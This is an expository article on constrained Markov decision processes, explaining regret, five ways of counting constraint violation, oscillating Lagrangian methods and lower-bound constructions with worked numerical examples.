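# How small regret and constraint violation can be together when learning a constrained Markov decision process

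## Constrained MDPs, regret, and how lower bounds are proved

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step when chance affects what happens. At each step, the system is in one of several states, the decision-maker picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the system moves at random to a next state. Reinforcement learning studies how to act well when the rules governing these moves are unknown. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost at each step and a limit on how much cost may build up on average. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a car that should reach its destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars. Most of the literature uses the formulation in Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

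A learner that starts without knowing the problem has to experiment, and some of what it tries will exceed the cost limit. Regret is the total reward it misses compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Constraint violation is the total cost it incurs above the limit. Upper and lower bounds describe how small the two can be at the same time. An upper bound is a guarantee for one particular algorithm, while a minimax lower bound is a value that no algorithm can beat on every problem in a given class.

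### The model

The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, and every episode begins in the same state s₁. There are S states and A actions. In state s at step h, action a earns a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, incurs a cost cₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and leads to state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). The learner does not know these probabilities. A policy π assigns a probability πₕ(a|s) to each action a in every state s at every step h.

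The value function of a policy gives the expected total reward from a given state and step to the end of the episode, and a second value function does the same for cost. What matters most is their value at the start. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a whole episode under π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. The task, as Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, set it out, is then

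maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where the threshold b lies between 0 and H. The constraint concerns an average. A policy with C(π) exactly equal to b will overshoot b in some episodes through bad luck, and it still satisfies the constraint.

The direction of the constraint varies between papers. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) requires total utility to be at least some level, while a cost formulation requires total cost to be at most b. Setting the cost at each step to one minus the utility, and b to H minus the required utility level, turns one problem into the other.

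Examples from here on use S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps and K = 1,000,000 episodes. The total reward is at most 20 per episode and 20 million over the whole run, so any regret bound above 20 million is vacuous. The square root of K, which appears throughout, is 1,000.

As a small invented example, suppose a careful policy earns 9 per episode at a cost of 4, a bold policy earns 15 at a cost of 8, and the threshold is b = 6. Suppose also that no policy costs less than the careful one, and that no policy earns more than a mixture of these two with the same cost.

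### Occupancy measures and why the best policy may randomise

In an ordinary MDP, one finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This method, which rests on Bellman's principle of optimality, can fail with a constraint because the threshold applies to the whole episode. Whether an action in one state keeps the total within the threshold depends on the cost the policy incurs in all the other states.

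The way round this is to change the unknowns. For a policy π, let qₕ(s,a) be the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The collection of these HSA numbers is the occupancy measure of π. Expected reward and expected cost are both plain weighted sums of its entries, and the conditions that make a set of numbers a genuine occupancy measure are linear too. The best policy is therefore the solution of a linear program:

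maximise Σ qₕ(s,a)·rₕ(s,a), summed over all h, s and a, subject to

Σ qₕ(s,a)·cₕ(s,a) ≤ b,

Σₐ qₕ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ Pₕ(s′|s,a)·qₕ(s,a) for every state s′ and every step h below H,

Σₐ q₁(s₁,a) = 1, and Σₐ q₁(s,a) = 0 for every other state s,

qₕ(s,a) ≥ 0 everywhere.

The second and third lines only require that all the probability leaving the states of one step arrives in the states of the next. A solution q gives the policy πₕ(a|s) = qₕ(s,a) / Σₐ′ qₕ(s,a′). With the numbers above, the program has 800 unknowns, 200 flow equations and one cost constraint.

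Those counts limit how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns, here 800. The flow equations and the cost constraint account for at most 201 of these, so at least 599 must come from the last line. At least 599 of the entries are therefore zero, and at most 201 are positive. Each of the 200 combinations of state and step needs at least one action with positive probability, so this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state at one step. (A combination that the policy never reaches drops out of the count together with its equation.) With N cost constraints, there are at most N randomised decisions. Zhou and colleagues give this proof and credit the result to Koole (1988) and Ross (1989).

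The invented case shows why even the one coin toss can be necessary. The careful policy costs two units less than the limit of 6, and the bold one costs two units more. Tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between them costs exactly 6 on average and earns 12, and neither policy alone can earn that much within the limit. Zhou and colleagues also show that randomising only at the start loses no generality, because any policy that randomises during an episode has the same occupancy measure as a single random choice, made at the start, among policies that never randomise.

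This is a practical problem for the many algorithms that choose a multiplier for cost and then solve an ordinary MDP with reward minus the multiplier times cost, which gives a deterministic policy. At a multiplier of 1.5 the careful and the bold policy are equally good, and at any other value one of them is strictly better. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier tends to switch between them, getting the mixture right only on average over many episodes. Whether that is good enough depends on how one counts violation.

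### Regret, violation and slack

Let π⋆ be the best policy that satisfies the constraint and πₖ the policy the learner plays in episode k. Then

Regret(K) = Σₖ [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)]

Violation(K) = Σₖ [C(πₖ) − b]

with both sums running over the K episodes. The second formula lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Other definitions forbid that, and the choice between them matters a good deal for which bounds hold.

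Neither total means much alone. A learner that plays the careful policy in every episode never violates the constraint, but it loses 3 units of reward each time, so its regret after a million episodes is 3 million. Its regret grows linearly because it never gets any closer to optimal. A learner that always plays the bold policy has a regret of minus 3 million, because it earns more than the best permitted policy does, and a violation of 2 million. Efroni and colleagues also note that the regret of a single episode may be negative, since a policy that breaks the constraint can earn more than π⋆. A lower bound on regret alone would therefore be false for CMDPs in general, and the learner that always plays the bold policy is a counterexample. A correct lower bound has to either tie the two totals together or cover only learners that stay safe.

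Two further quantities describe how much room the constraint leaves. The Slater margin ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the threshold:

ζ = b − (smallest C(π) over all policies π).

The name comes from Slater's condition in convex optimisation, which requires a point that strictly satisfies the constraints. In the invented case, ζ = 6 − 4 = 2. If ζ were zero, the learner would have to find the lowest-cost policy exactly to be feasible.

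The baseline margin d depends on what the learner is told in advance. A learner that must stay safe from the first episode cannot begin by experimenting, so the usual assumption is that it is given one safe policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes the learner is given a policy and an upper limit β < b on its expected cost, and d is b − β. Therefore 0 < d ≤ ζ ≤ H. The margin d can be smaller than ζ for two reasons. The baseline may be a poor choice, such as one that plays the bold policy in a quarter of episodes and so has an expected cost of 5. The baseline may also be the careful policy itself, but with a guarantee only that its expected cost is at most 5. In both cases d = 1, and the learner does not know that ζ = 2.

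### Why published bounds are hard to compare

In a bound, O(x) means at most a constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. A tilde, as in Õ(x), also hides logarithmic factors.

The value of √(H²SAT) depends on what T stands for. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) use the expression for a lower bound on regret in ordinary MDPs, with T as the number of episodes. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) prints the same expression with T as the total number of steps, HK. Ignoring constants, the running numbers give about 126,000 under the first definition and about 566,000 under the second, which is larger by a factor of √20, the square root of the horizon.

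The two readings correspond to different problems. In a time-homogeneous process, the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner faces SA = 40 unknown distributions. In a time-inhomogeneous process, they may change from step to step, so there are HSA = 800. Domingues and colleagues give √(H²SAK) for the homogeneous case, when rewritten in episodes, and √(H³SAK) for the inhomogeneous case. The second is the survey's formula with T = HK substituted. As printed, the two expressions appear to agree.

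A third source of confusion is the state count. Zuo and Stradi use layered state spaces, in which each state belongs to one step and the process moves from each layer to the next. Any episodic CMDP can be put in this form by making a separate copy of every state for every step, but the number of states, which they write |X|, is then roughly HS, or about 200 when S is 10. Their regret bound for an algorithm called S-OPS has the leading term L²|X|√(|A|T)/d, where L is the horizon and T is the number of episodes. For a process that was not originally layered, this term becomes H³S√(AK)/d. Mistaking |X| for S would understate it by a factor of 20.

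Margins are measured in units of total cost, so they can exceed one. With ζ = 2, a bound proportional to 1/ζ² looks better than one proportional to 1/ζ, since the factors are 1/4 and 1/2. Zuo and Stradi point out that one should divide the margin by the horizon when comparing with problems whose costs lie between 0 and 1. With a horizon of 20, the margin becomes 2/20 = 0.1, and the two factors become 100 and 10. Whether a quadratic dependence on the margin is worse than a linear one therefore depends on the powers of H that multiply it.

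Last come plain clashes of letters. The symbol ρ has a different meaning in each of three of these papers.

| Work | Episodes | Horizon | Threshold | Slater margin | Meaning of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | K | H | α | no symbol of its own | reward given up by a strictly safe policy, divided by its slack |
| Zhou and colleagues | K | H | ρ | δ | required level of utility |
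| Liu and colleagues | K | H | b | ζ | not used |
| Zuo and Stradi | T | L | α | ρ | Slater margin |

All bounds below use S, A, H, K, b, ζ and d, whatever letters the original has.

### Two instances that look alike

A lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm. The usual proof constructs two problems, or instances, that produce nearly the same data but require different behaviour. Because the learner can react only to the data it sees, it behaves almost the same way in both instances and so does badly in at least one. Domingues and colleagues use a whole family of such instances instead of two, which is how the numbers of states and actions enter their bounds.

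Making this precise takes a measure of how alike two sources of data are. The standard one is relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P,Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. It is zero when P and Q coincide and infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out. For two coins that land heads with probability p and q it becomes

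kl(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so K tosses give K times the divergence of one toss. Domingues and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that chooses its own observations. If two MDPs differ only in their transitions, the divergence between the complete histories is a sum over all steps, states and actions. Each term is the expected number of visits under the first MDP times the divergence between the two transition distributions, so the learner can tell the MDPs apart only by going where their transitions differ. The learner's choices add no term of their own, because the algorithm responds to a given history in the same way in both MDPs and its probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio.

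The second tool converts divergence into unavoidable error. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality says that for any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P,Q)).

Let E be the event that the learner behaves in the way that is wrong under P, and choose the instances so that the opposite behaviour is wrong under Q. The left side of the inequality is then the sum of two error probabilities, which is bounded away from zero as long as the divergence stays bounded.

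Now the coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 0.5 + 1/√K, which is 0.501 for K = 1,000,000. Writing ε for the difference, the divergence of a single toss works out as

kl(0.5, 0.5 + ε) = −½ log(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε².

With ε = 1/√K this is about 2/K, so K tosses give about 2 nats however large K is. After a million tosses, the two error probabilities of any test must therefore add up to at least ½e⁻² ≈ 0.068. The fair coin gives 500,000 heads on average and the biased one 501,000, each with a standard deviation of about 500. The best test sets its threshold at 500,500 heads and errs about 16 percent of the time with either coin, so the smallest achievable sum is about 0.32. The inequality's bound is nearly five times smaller than this, which affects the constant in a lower bound but not how the bound grows with K.

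*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) recovers some of that loss with a version of the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality that has e^(−1/e) ≈ 0.69 in place of the ½, which raises 0.068 to 0.094. The better-known alternative, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the difference |P(E) − Q(E)| by √(KL/2). At 2 nats that bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to about 1.594 nats, and beyond that the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is tighter in its original square-root form, which is slightly sharper than the one used here. Zhou and colleagues use the same two biases, 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/√K, in a lower bound for CMDPs. Their last line omits a minus sign, so it has a factor of e² where the inequality gives e⁻². The corrected bound still grows with √K, but its constant is about 55 times smaller.

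Taking ε of order 1/√K makes the lower bound as large as possible, up to a constant factor. Suppose that wrong behaviour loses ε per episode, so that a learner that behaves wrongly in all K episodes loses Kε. Increasing ε raises the loss from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to avoid. The lower bound on total loss across the two instances is Kε · ½exp(−2Kε²). It is largest at ε = 1/(2√K), where it equals about 0.15√K; at ε = 1/√K it is about 0.07√K. Any ε of this order gives a bound that grows like √K, which is the source of the square root in nearly every result on the subject.

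In a constrained problem, confusing two possible worlds can cause constraint violation in one and regret in the other. Suppose the bold policy has an average cost of 8 because it reaches a bad state with probability 0.5, incurring a cost of 16, and otherwise incurs no cost. If the true probability is 0.501, the average cost is 8.016, and the correct share of bold episodes falls from 50 percent to about 49.8. A learner that keeps to 50 percent in that world exceeds the threshold by 0.008 per episode, or 8,000 over the run. A learner that moves to 49.8 percent when the probability is 0.5 loses about 12,000 in reward. The learner gets evidence about the probability only when it plays the bold policy, about 500,000 times, so the divergence between the two worlds is near 1 nat and the error probabilities of any test between them add up to at least 0.18. Choosing 49.9 percent in both worlds does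 not help much, because the violation is still about 4,000 when the probability is 0.501 and the regret is 6,000 when it is 0.5.

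## Five ways of counting constraint violation

Under the violation formula used so far, a learner can break the constraint in half its episodes and still have zero total violation. Papers on CMDPs also use several stricter requirements, often under the same name.

### The definitions

Write [x]₊ for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise, and let δ be a small probability of failure that the user accepts. Signed violation in expectation is the earlier sum, averaged over all the randomness of a run:

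E[ Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b) ].

Zhou and colleagues measure violation this way, and regret too. A bound B on signed violation with high probability requires instead that

Pr( Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b) ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − δ.

C(πₖ) already averages over the randomness within an episode, but the total still varies from run to run because the learner picks its policies using random data. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds on the signed total that hold after every episode, so a learner cannot build up a large violation and cancel it later. It can still play safely first and use the slack from those episodes to offset later violations.

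Positive violation drops the negative terms:

Σₖ [C(πₖ) − b]₊.

Many authors call totals of this kind "strong" and signed totals "weak". A bound on positive violation may again hold in expectation or with high probability.

A learner is safe in every episode if

Pr( C(πₖ) ≤ b for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

δ is the failure probability for the whole run, not for each episode. The learner needs the baseline policy here. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* cites a proof that the learner must know a strictly safe policy even in simple bandit problems, which have no states to move between.

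Safety at every step changes the constraint itself. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, attach a cost c(s) to each state and call a state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold τ. A policy is feasible only if it has no chance at all of entering an unsafe state. It must therefore also avoid any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe one, either at once or later. Violation is the sum

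Σₖ Σₕ [c(sₖₕ) − τ]₊,

where sₖₕ is the state the learner actually visits at step h of episode k. A learner that does not know which states are unsafe cannot keep this sum at zero, so Xiong and colleagues bound how fast it grows.

### Which guarantee implies which

Positive violation is zero exactly when every episode is safe, so the two events have the same probability. Positive violation is never smaller than signed violation, so any upper bound on positive violation also bounds signed violation.

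To turn a high-probability bound into a bound on expected violation, we must add a term for the case where the bound fails. In the running example H = 20 and b = 6, so the violation is at most 14 per episode. If a bound B fails with probability δ, the expected violation over K episodes is therefore at most B + 14δK. The extra term is only 14 when δ = 1/K, but it is 700,000 when δ = 0.05.

The converse of each implication is false. Suppose a learner tosses a coin once before the run to choose between a policy that exceeds the threshold by 1 unit and one that stays 1 unit below it, then plays the chosen policy in every episode. After a million episodes, its expected signed violation is zero, but its actual violation is a million with probability 1/2. A learner that exceeds the threshold by 1/√k in episode k has a positive violation of only about 2,000 after a million episodes, but it violates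 the constraint in every episode.

Step-wise safety can be added to the chain only if the thresholds match. Suppose τ = b/H = 0.3 and cost depends only on the state. A policy that visits no state costing more than 0.3 has a total cost of at most 6, so it also satisfies the episode constraint. More generally, expected step-wise violation is at least as large as expected positive violation, because the step-wise sum allows no offsetting even within an episode. This comparison is a short calculation, not a theorem of Xiong and colleagues. With τ = 0.5, step-wise safety no longer implies episode safety, since a policy could cost 10 without entering an unsafe state.

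The implication also covers only violation, not regret. Xiong and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that never enters an unsafe state, which may earn much less reward than π⋆. An algorithm can therefore have low regret by their measure while its regret against the usual benchmark, π⋆, grows linearly.

### A learner that alternates

The careful policy costs 4 and earns 9, and the bold one costs 8 and earns 15. Choosing the bold policy with probability ¾ at the start of an episode, and the careful one otherwise, costs 7 and earns 13.5 on average. Choosing the bold policy with probability ¼ costs 5 and earns 10.5. Suppose a learner alternates between these two mixtures for a million episodes.

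| Definition | Result for the alternating learner |
|---|---|
| Signed violation in expectation | 0 |
| Signed violation with high probability | 0 in every run |
| Positive violation | 500,000 |
| Safe in every episode | fails in 500,000 episodes |
| Step-wise violation with τ = 0.3 | 1 million to 4.2 million, in expectation |

The last entry is a range because it depends on how the costs are spread within an episode. Overall, the learner plays the bold policy half the time. If that policy's cost of 8 is spread evenly, each step costs 0.4, and the excess over 0.3 adds up to 2 per episode. If the cost is concentrated in eight steps costing 1 each, the excess is 5.6. By the same calculation, the careful policy's excess is between 0 and 2.8, so even a policy well under the episode threshold can be unsafe at individual steps.

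Per-episode safety is judged by a policy's expected cost, averaged over any coin toss that is part of the policy. A learner that plays careful or bold with equal probability in every episode therefore has C(πₖ) = 6 each time and counts as perfectly safe. If it alternated between the two instead, it would incur the same cost on average but count as unsafe in half its episodes. S-OPS, the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi analyse, relies on the coin toss being part of the policy. Before each episode it tosses a weighted coin between the known safe policy and a more promising policy that may break the constraint, with the weight chosen so that the mixture's expected cost stays within the threshold.

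Regret also has signed and positive versions. The earlier formula gives signed regret, while positive regret sums [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)]₊. The alternating learner earns 1.5 more than π⋆ in one episode and 1.5 less in the next, so the differences cancel and its signed regret is zero, but its positive regret is 750,000. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving too carefully afterwards. Signed violation makes more sense when the cost does average out, as fuel use does against a yearly budget.

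The choice matters less for regret than for violation. If rewards follow a fixed distribution and the learner is safe in every episode, it cannot do better than π⋆ in any episode, so signed and positive regret are equal. In the invented example, each unit of cost above the threshold adds at most 1.5 units of reward, so positive regret exceeds signed regret by at most 1.5 times the positive violation. The alternating learner reaches that limit. The equality fails in the setting of Zuo and Stradi, where an adversary may change the losses from one episode to the next, because a safe policy can then do better in a single episode than the policy that is best over the whole run.

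### Cancellation and why multipliers oscillate

Efroni and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020, when they analyzed four algorithms. Two solve a linear program in every episode and have bounds on positive regret and positive violation. The other two adjust a multiplier on the cost, and Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed totals, which allow what the paper called "error cancellations".

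The linear programs avoid cancellation because their constraint applies to each episode separately. The first of these algorithms, OptCMDP, keeps a set of models that fit the data and picks a policy that meets the threshold in the most favourable of them. The policy's true cost can then exceed b by at most the error in the model. These errors shrink as data comes in, and their sum has no negative terms. The drawback is that the program is large, with on the order of S²HA unknowns, about 8,000 in the running example.

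Multiplier methods are cheaper because they only have to handle ordinary MDPs. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b),

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of a unit of cost. A dual algorithm finds the policy that maximises L at the current price, and then updates the price to

λₖ₊₁ = [λₖ + η(C(πₖ) − b)]₊,

where η is a step size. Suppose the learner already knows the model, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The bold policy is best while λ is below 1.5, and each time the learner plays it the price rises by 0.2. After eight episodes λ is 1.6, so the learner switches to the careful policy, which lowers the price to 1.4. From then on it alternates between bold and careful forever.

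The update also explains why the signed total stays small. Every change in the price records a violation or a saving, so adding up the updates gives

Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b) ≤ λₖ₊₁/η,

with k on the right equal to the last episode. In the example that is 1.6/0.1 = 16, even after a million episodes. The positive violation is about 1 million. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 1.5, but the policy still jumps between costs of 4 and 8.

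A primal-dual algorithm changes its policy gradually, but this does not solve the problem. While cost is above b, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. By the time the policy is cautious enough to bring cost back to b, the multiplier is too high, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious. Cost then drops below b, the multiplier falls, and the cycle starts again. Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker bounds came from the optimisation method rather than a flaw in their analysis, since the standard convergence results for such methods cover only the average of the policies.

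In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) tested the primal-dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues on randomly generated CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps. It kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. Changing the learning rate altered how fast it oscillated but not how far. A version with extra terms in the Lagrangian to damp the oscillation settled down, although the original did better on the signed totals. They chose rewards that conflicted with safety, because otherwise the algorithm would have oscillated little. The results therefore show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

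Efroni and colleagues left open whether any multiplier method could keep positive violation sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than K. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dual method can, provided it is given a strictly safe policy. The damped method of 2024 does not need such a policy, and Stradi and colleagues later reduced the growth to √K, up to logarithmic factors.

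Cancellation also makes violation look easier to remove than it is. If the dual learner above uses tightening, planning with a stricter threshold of 5.999 instead of the real 6, its signed violation falls by about 1,000, from 16 to well below zero. Its positive violation falls only from about 1,000,000 to 999,500, because it still plays the bold policy in almost half of all episodes. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, point out that a margin chosen to offset the signed total fails when violations can't cancel. In addition to tightening, they damp the oscillation, and they shrink the margin no faster than the errors it has to cover.

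### The policy returned at the end

The user may want to keep a single policy after learning ends. The simplest choice is the average policy, which draws one of the K played policies uniformly at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected cost is b plus the signed violation divided by K, and its expected reward is R(π⋆) minus the signed regret divided by K, so signed bounds are enough here. The alternating learner's average policy has an expected cost of exactly 6 and an expected reward of 12, which is optimal.

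This works only if the user makes a fresh draw each time. A user who draws once and keeps the result will have the policy with cost 7 half the time. The mixture can also be turned into one ordinary policy. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average of the K occupancy measures is itself an occupancy measure and belongs to some policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) includes this equivalence as a lemma. Averaging the action probabilities directly would not work, because the policies reach each state with different probabilities. Computing the equivalent policy exactly requires the true transition probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues devote a separate phase of their algorithm to estimating the occupancy measure.

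A signed bound in expectation is weaker even for this purpose. The learner that tosses a single coin before the run has an expected violation of zero, but in half of all runs its average policy has cost 7, which a high-probability bound rules out.

Positive violation also limits how many individual policies can be bad. If the total is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the threshold by ε or more, as Müller and colleagues observe in both papers. With V = 20,000 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 200,000 of the million episodes, so a single policy drawn at random exceeds the threshold by less than 0.1, if at all, with probability at least 80 percent. The last policy could still be one of the bad ones. Ruling that out requires either safety in every episode or a proof that the policies themselves converge (last-iterate convergence). Safety in every episode makes the last policy safe but not necessarily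 good, because the final episode can be poor even when total regret is small. Similarly, a small step-wise total limits the excess cost of the unsafe states that the average policy visits, but it doesn't ensure that the last policy avoids them.

### Lower bounds carry over in one direction only

An upper bound on violation under a stricter definition also holds under a looser one, while a lower bound under a looser definition also holds under a stricter one. For example, if every learner with small regret must have a signed violation of at least some amount, its positive violation must be at least as large. A lower bound on positive violation does not imply the same bound on signed violation, because negative violations may cancel the positive ones in the signed sum.

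Take learners that may play only the careful or the bold policy in each episode, with no coin toss. Every careful episode adds 3 to positive regret, and every bold one adds 2 to positive violation. For every such learner, then,

(positive regret)/3 + (positive violation)/2 = K.

At least one of the two totals must grow linearly, even though the learner knows the model perfectly. This is false for signed totals, because strict rotation makes both zero.

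The same caution applies to the published bounds. A lower bound for learners that are safe in every episode may depend on the baseline margin d, because such a learner cannot try anything risky until it has enough evidence. A learner that only has to keep a signed total low can explore first and compensate later, or become careful when its running total gets too high. A lower bound of order √K on expected violation also does not contradict a bound that fails with probability 0.05, because that failure probability allows an extra 700,000 of expected violation in the running example.

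## The regret that is unavoidable even without constraints

Any algorithm for learning a CMDP would incur some regret even without the constraint, because it has to find a good policy by trial and error. Domingues and colleagues proved that, in ordinary MDPs whose transitions may change from step to step, every algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times √(H³SAK) on some instance.

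Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already claimed this rate in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), but they gave only the intuition and called the formal proof an easy exercise. Domingues and colleagues wrote out a full proof using a different construction.

### One hidden combination

Each episode starts in a waiting state, where the learner may stay for a limited number of steps. Two other states, one good and one bad, are absorbing, meaning that the process stays there until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed step onwards, so the learner loses nothing by waiting first.

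The remaining S − 3 states form a tree. The learner enters the tree at its root when it leaves the waiting state, and each action takes it down a different branch until it reaches a leaf. There it takes one more action, which leads to the good state with probability ½ and to the bad state otherwise. The only exception is one action at one particular leaf and step, which leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε.

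With four actions, the tree has a root and four leaves. These five states and the three special ones make eight, so the other two of our ten can be spare absorbing states. Suppose the learner must leave the waiting state at one of the first six steps. It reaches a leaf two steps later, between steps 3 and 8, and the good state gives reward during the last 12 steps. There are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations of step, leaf and action. A policy that misses the right combination collects an average reward of 6 per episode, while the best policy averages 6 + 12ε.

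### Counting the trials

In general, the number of possible departure steps is proportional to H and the number of leaves is proportional to S, so the number of combinations is proportional to HSA. The learner crosses the tree once per episode, so it tests exactly one combination per episode. The wrong combinations all behave identically, so testing one of them gives no hint about which one is right.

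If the learner divides its K episodes evenly, each combination gets K/(HSA) trials, or 1,250 in the running example. As with the two coins earlier, n trials cannot reliably detect a bias much smaller than 1/√n. The gap ε can therefore be about √(HSA/K), here 0.028, and still be hard to detect. Missing the right combination costs about Hε per episode, because the good state pays for a number of steps proportional to H. Over the whole run the loss is about

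K × H × √(HSA/K) = √(H³SAK).

In numbers, that is 0.57 per episode and 566,000 in total, out of a possible 20 million.

A real learner would not divide its trials evenly, since it can drop combinations that look poor. Domingues and colleagues deal with this by comparing each instance with a reference MDP in which all M combinations are equally good. The trials in the reference MDP add up to K, so the average combination gets K/M. Raising the probability for one combination changes the data only in episodes that test it. If the learner rarely tests that combination in the reference MDP, it behaves almost the same way after the change, so it rarely picks the combination that is now best.

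To make this precise, they combine Pinsker's inequality with the formula for the divergence between two MDPs. Averaged over the M possible positions of the better combination, the learner picks it in at most a fraction

1/M + √2·ε·√(K/M)

of the episodes. Every other episode loses Gε, so for at least one position

Regret(K) ≥ K·G·ε·(1 − 1/M − √2·ε·√(K/M)).

The right side is largest at ε = (1 − 1/M)·√(M/K)/(2√2), where it equals G(1 − 1/M)²√(MK)/(4√2). The paper mistakenly omits the square on (1 − 1/M), but the theorem's stated constant still holds because its assumptions make M at least 8.

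For the instance with G = 12 and M = 96, the best ε is about 0.0034 and the bound is about 20,400. The learner picks the wrong combination in about half the episodes and loses 0.041 each time. With this tree, allowing more or fewer than six departure steps would give a smaller bound. The general theorem has the constant 1/(48√6), or about 0.0085, which would give a bound of only 4,800, partly because the proof rounds down the number of leaves and the number of steps that give reward. The figure of 566,000 therefore shows how the bound scales, but the regret proved unavoidable in the running example is much smaller.

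### Where the bound applies

The theorem requires K ≥ HSA, which is 800 episodes here. With fewer episodes there is less than one trial per combination. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound for every K, which is the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK, again up to a constant. The two expressions are equal at K = HSA. Below that, the learner may lose a constant fraction of all the available reward.

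The tree must also be shallow enough to cross in about a third of the episode. Otherwise, the proof uses only part of the state space, and S in the bound becomes A^(H/3 − 2). With four actions and 20 steps this is about 645, so adding states beyond that number no longer raises the bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof without a tree. It divides the states into S/2 separate two-state learning problems and spreads the K episodes across them, with each episode starting in one problem.

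*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose expected regret is at most a constant times √(H³SAK), so when K is large, the lower bound cannot be raised by more than a constant factor.

### When transitions are the same at every step

One factor of H under the square root comes from the choice of when to leave the waiting state. For the time-homogeneous case, Domingues and colleagues remove that state, start each episode at the root of the tree, and make the better leaf and action the same at every step. That leaves about SA combinations with K/(SA) trials each, which is 25,000 in the running example. The gap that stays hidden shrinks to √(SA/K), about 0.006, while the reward at stake is still of order H. The loss becomes

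K × H × √(SA/K) = √(H²SAK),

or about 126,000 before constants.

The construction that Jin and colleagues sketched has no waiting state, but the extra factor arises in a similar way. It uses two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives none. In the state without reward, one action is slightly more likely than the other to lead to the rewarding state. If the better action is the same at every step, all HK steps can provide evidence about it. If each step has its own better action, only K steps can provide evidence about each one, so the difference in probability that can go undetected is √H times larger. Their lower bound does not contradict the earlier upper bound of order √(H²SAK) by Azar, Osband and Munos, because the earlier bound assumes that transitions stay the same throughout the episode.

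### Adding a constraint that never binds

We can turn the hard MDP into a CMDP by adding the same cost everywhere:

cₕ(s,a) = (b − ζ)/H for every step, state and action.

Every policy then has an expected cost of b − ζ. With b = 6 and ζ = 2, each step costs 0.2 and each episode costs 4. The Slater margin is ζ, as required, and we can choose any ζ between 0 and b. All policies are feasible, so the best feasible policy is the best policy in the original MDP, and regret is the same in both problems. The costs carry no information about the hidden combination.

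If a CMDP algorithm had regret below the lower bound on all of these instances, we could run it on the original MDPs by giving it the constant cost, which would contradict the theorem. The lower bound of order √(H³SAK) therefore holds for CMDPs too, whatever the value of ζ.

This is a short derivation from the published theorem. It holds for any allowed violation, and under all five ways of counting it, because no policy in these instances can exceed the threshold. A learner that must be safe in every episode gains nothing from having a baseline policy, since all policies are safe. Step-wise safety also holds if the limit per step is b/H = 0.3, because every step has cost 0.2. Xiong and colleagues use the same idea to extend an unconstrained lower bound to their step-wise problem.

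The bound is consistent with the negative regret of the learner that always plays the bold policy. That learner earns more reward by breaking the constraint, but no policy can break the constraint in the instances built here, and a minimax bound requires only one bad instance for each algorithm.

This bound does not depend on the constraint, so it cannot show how regret grows when there is little slack. Showing that requires an instance in which staying safe reduces reward. Zuo and Stradi use such an instance for learners with zero violation, and their lower bound includes a term of order √K/ζ.

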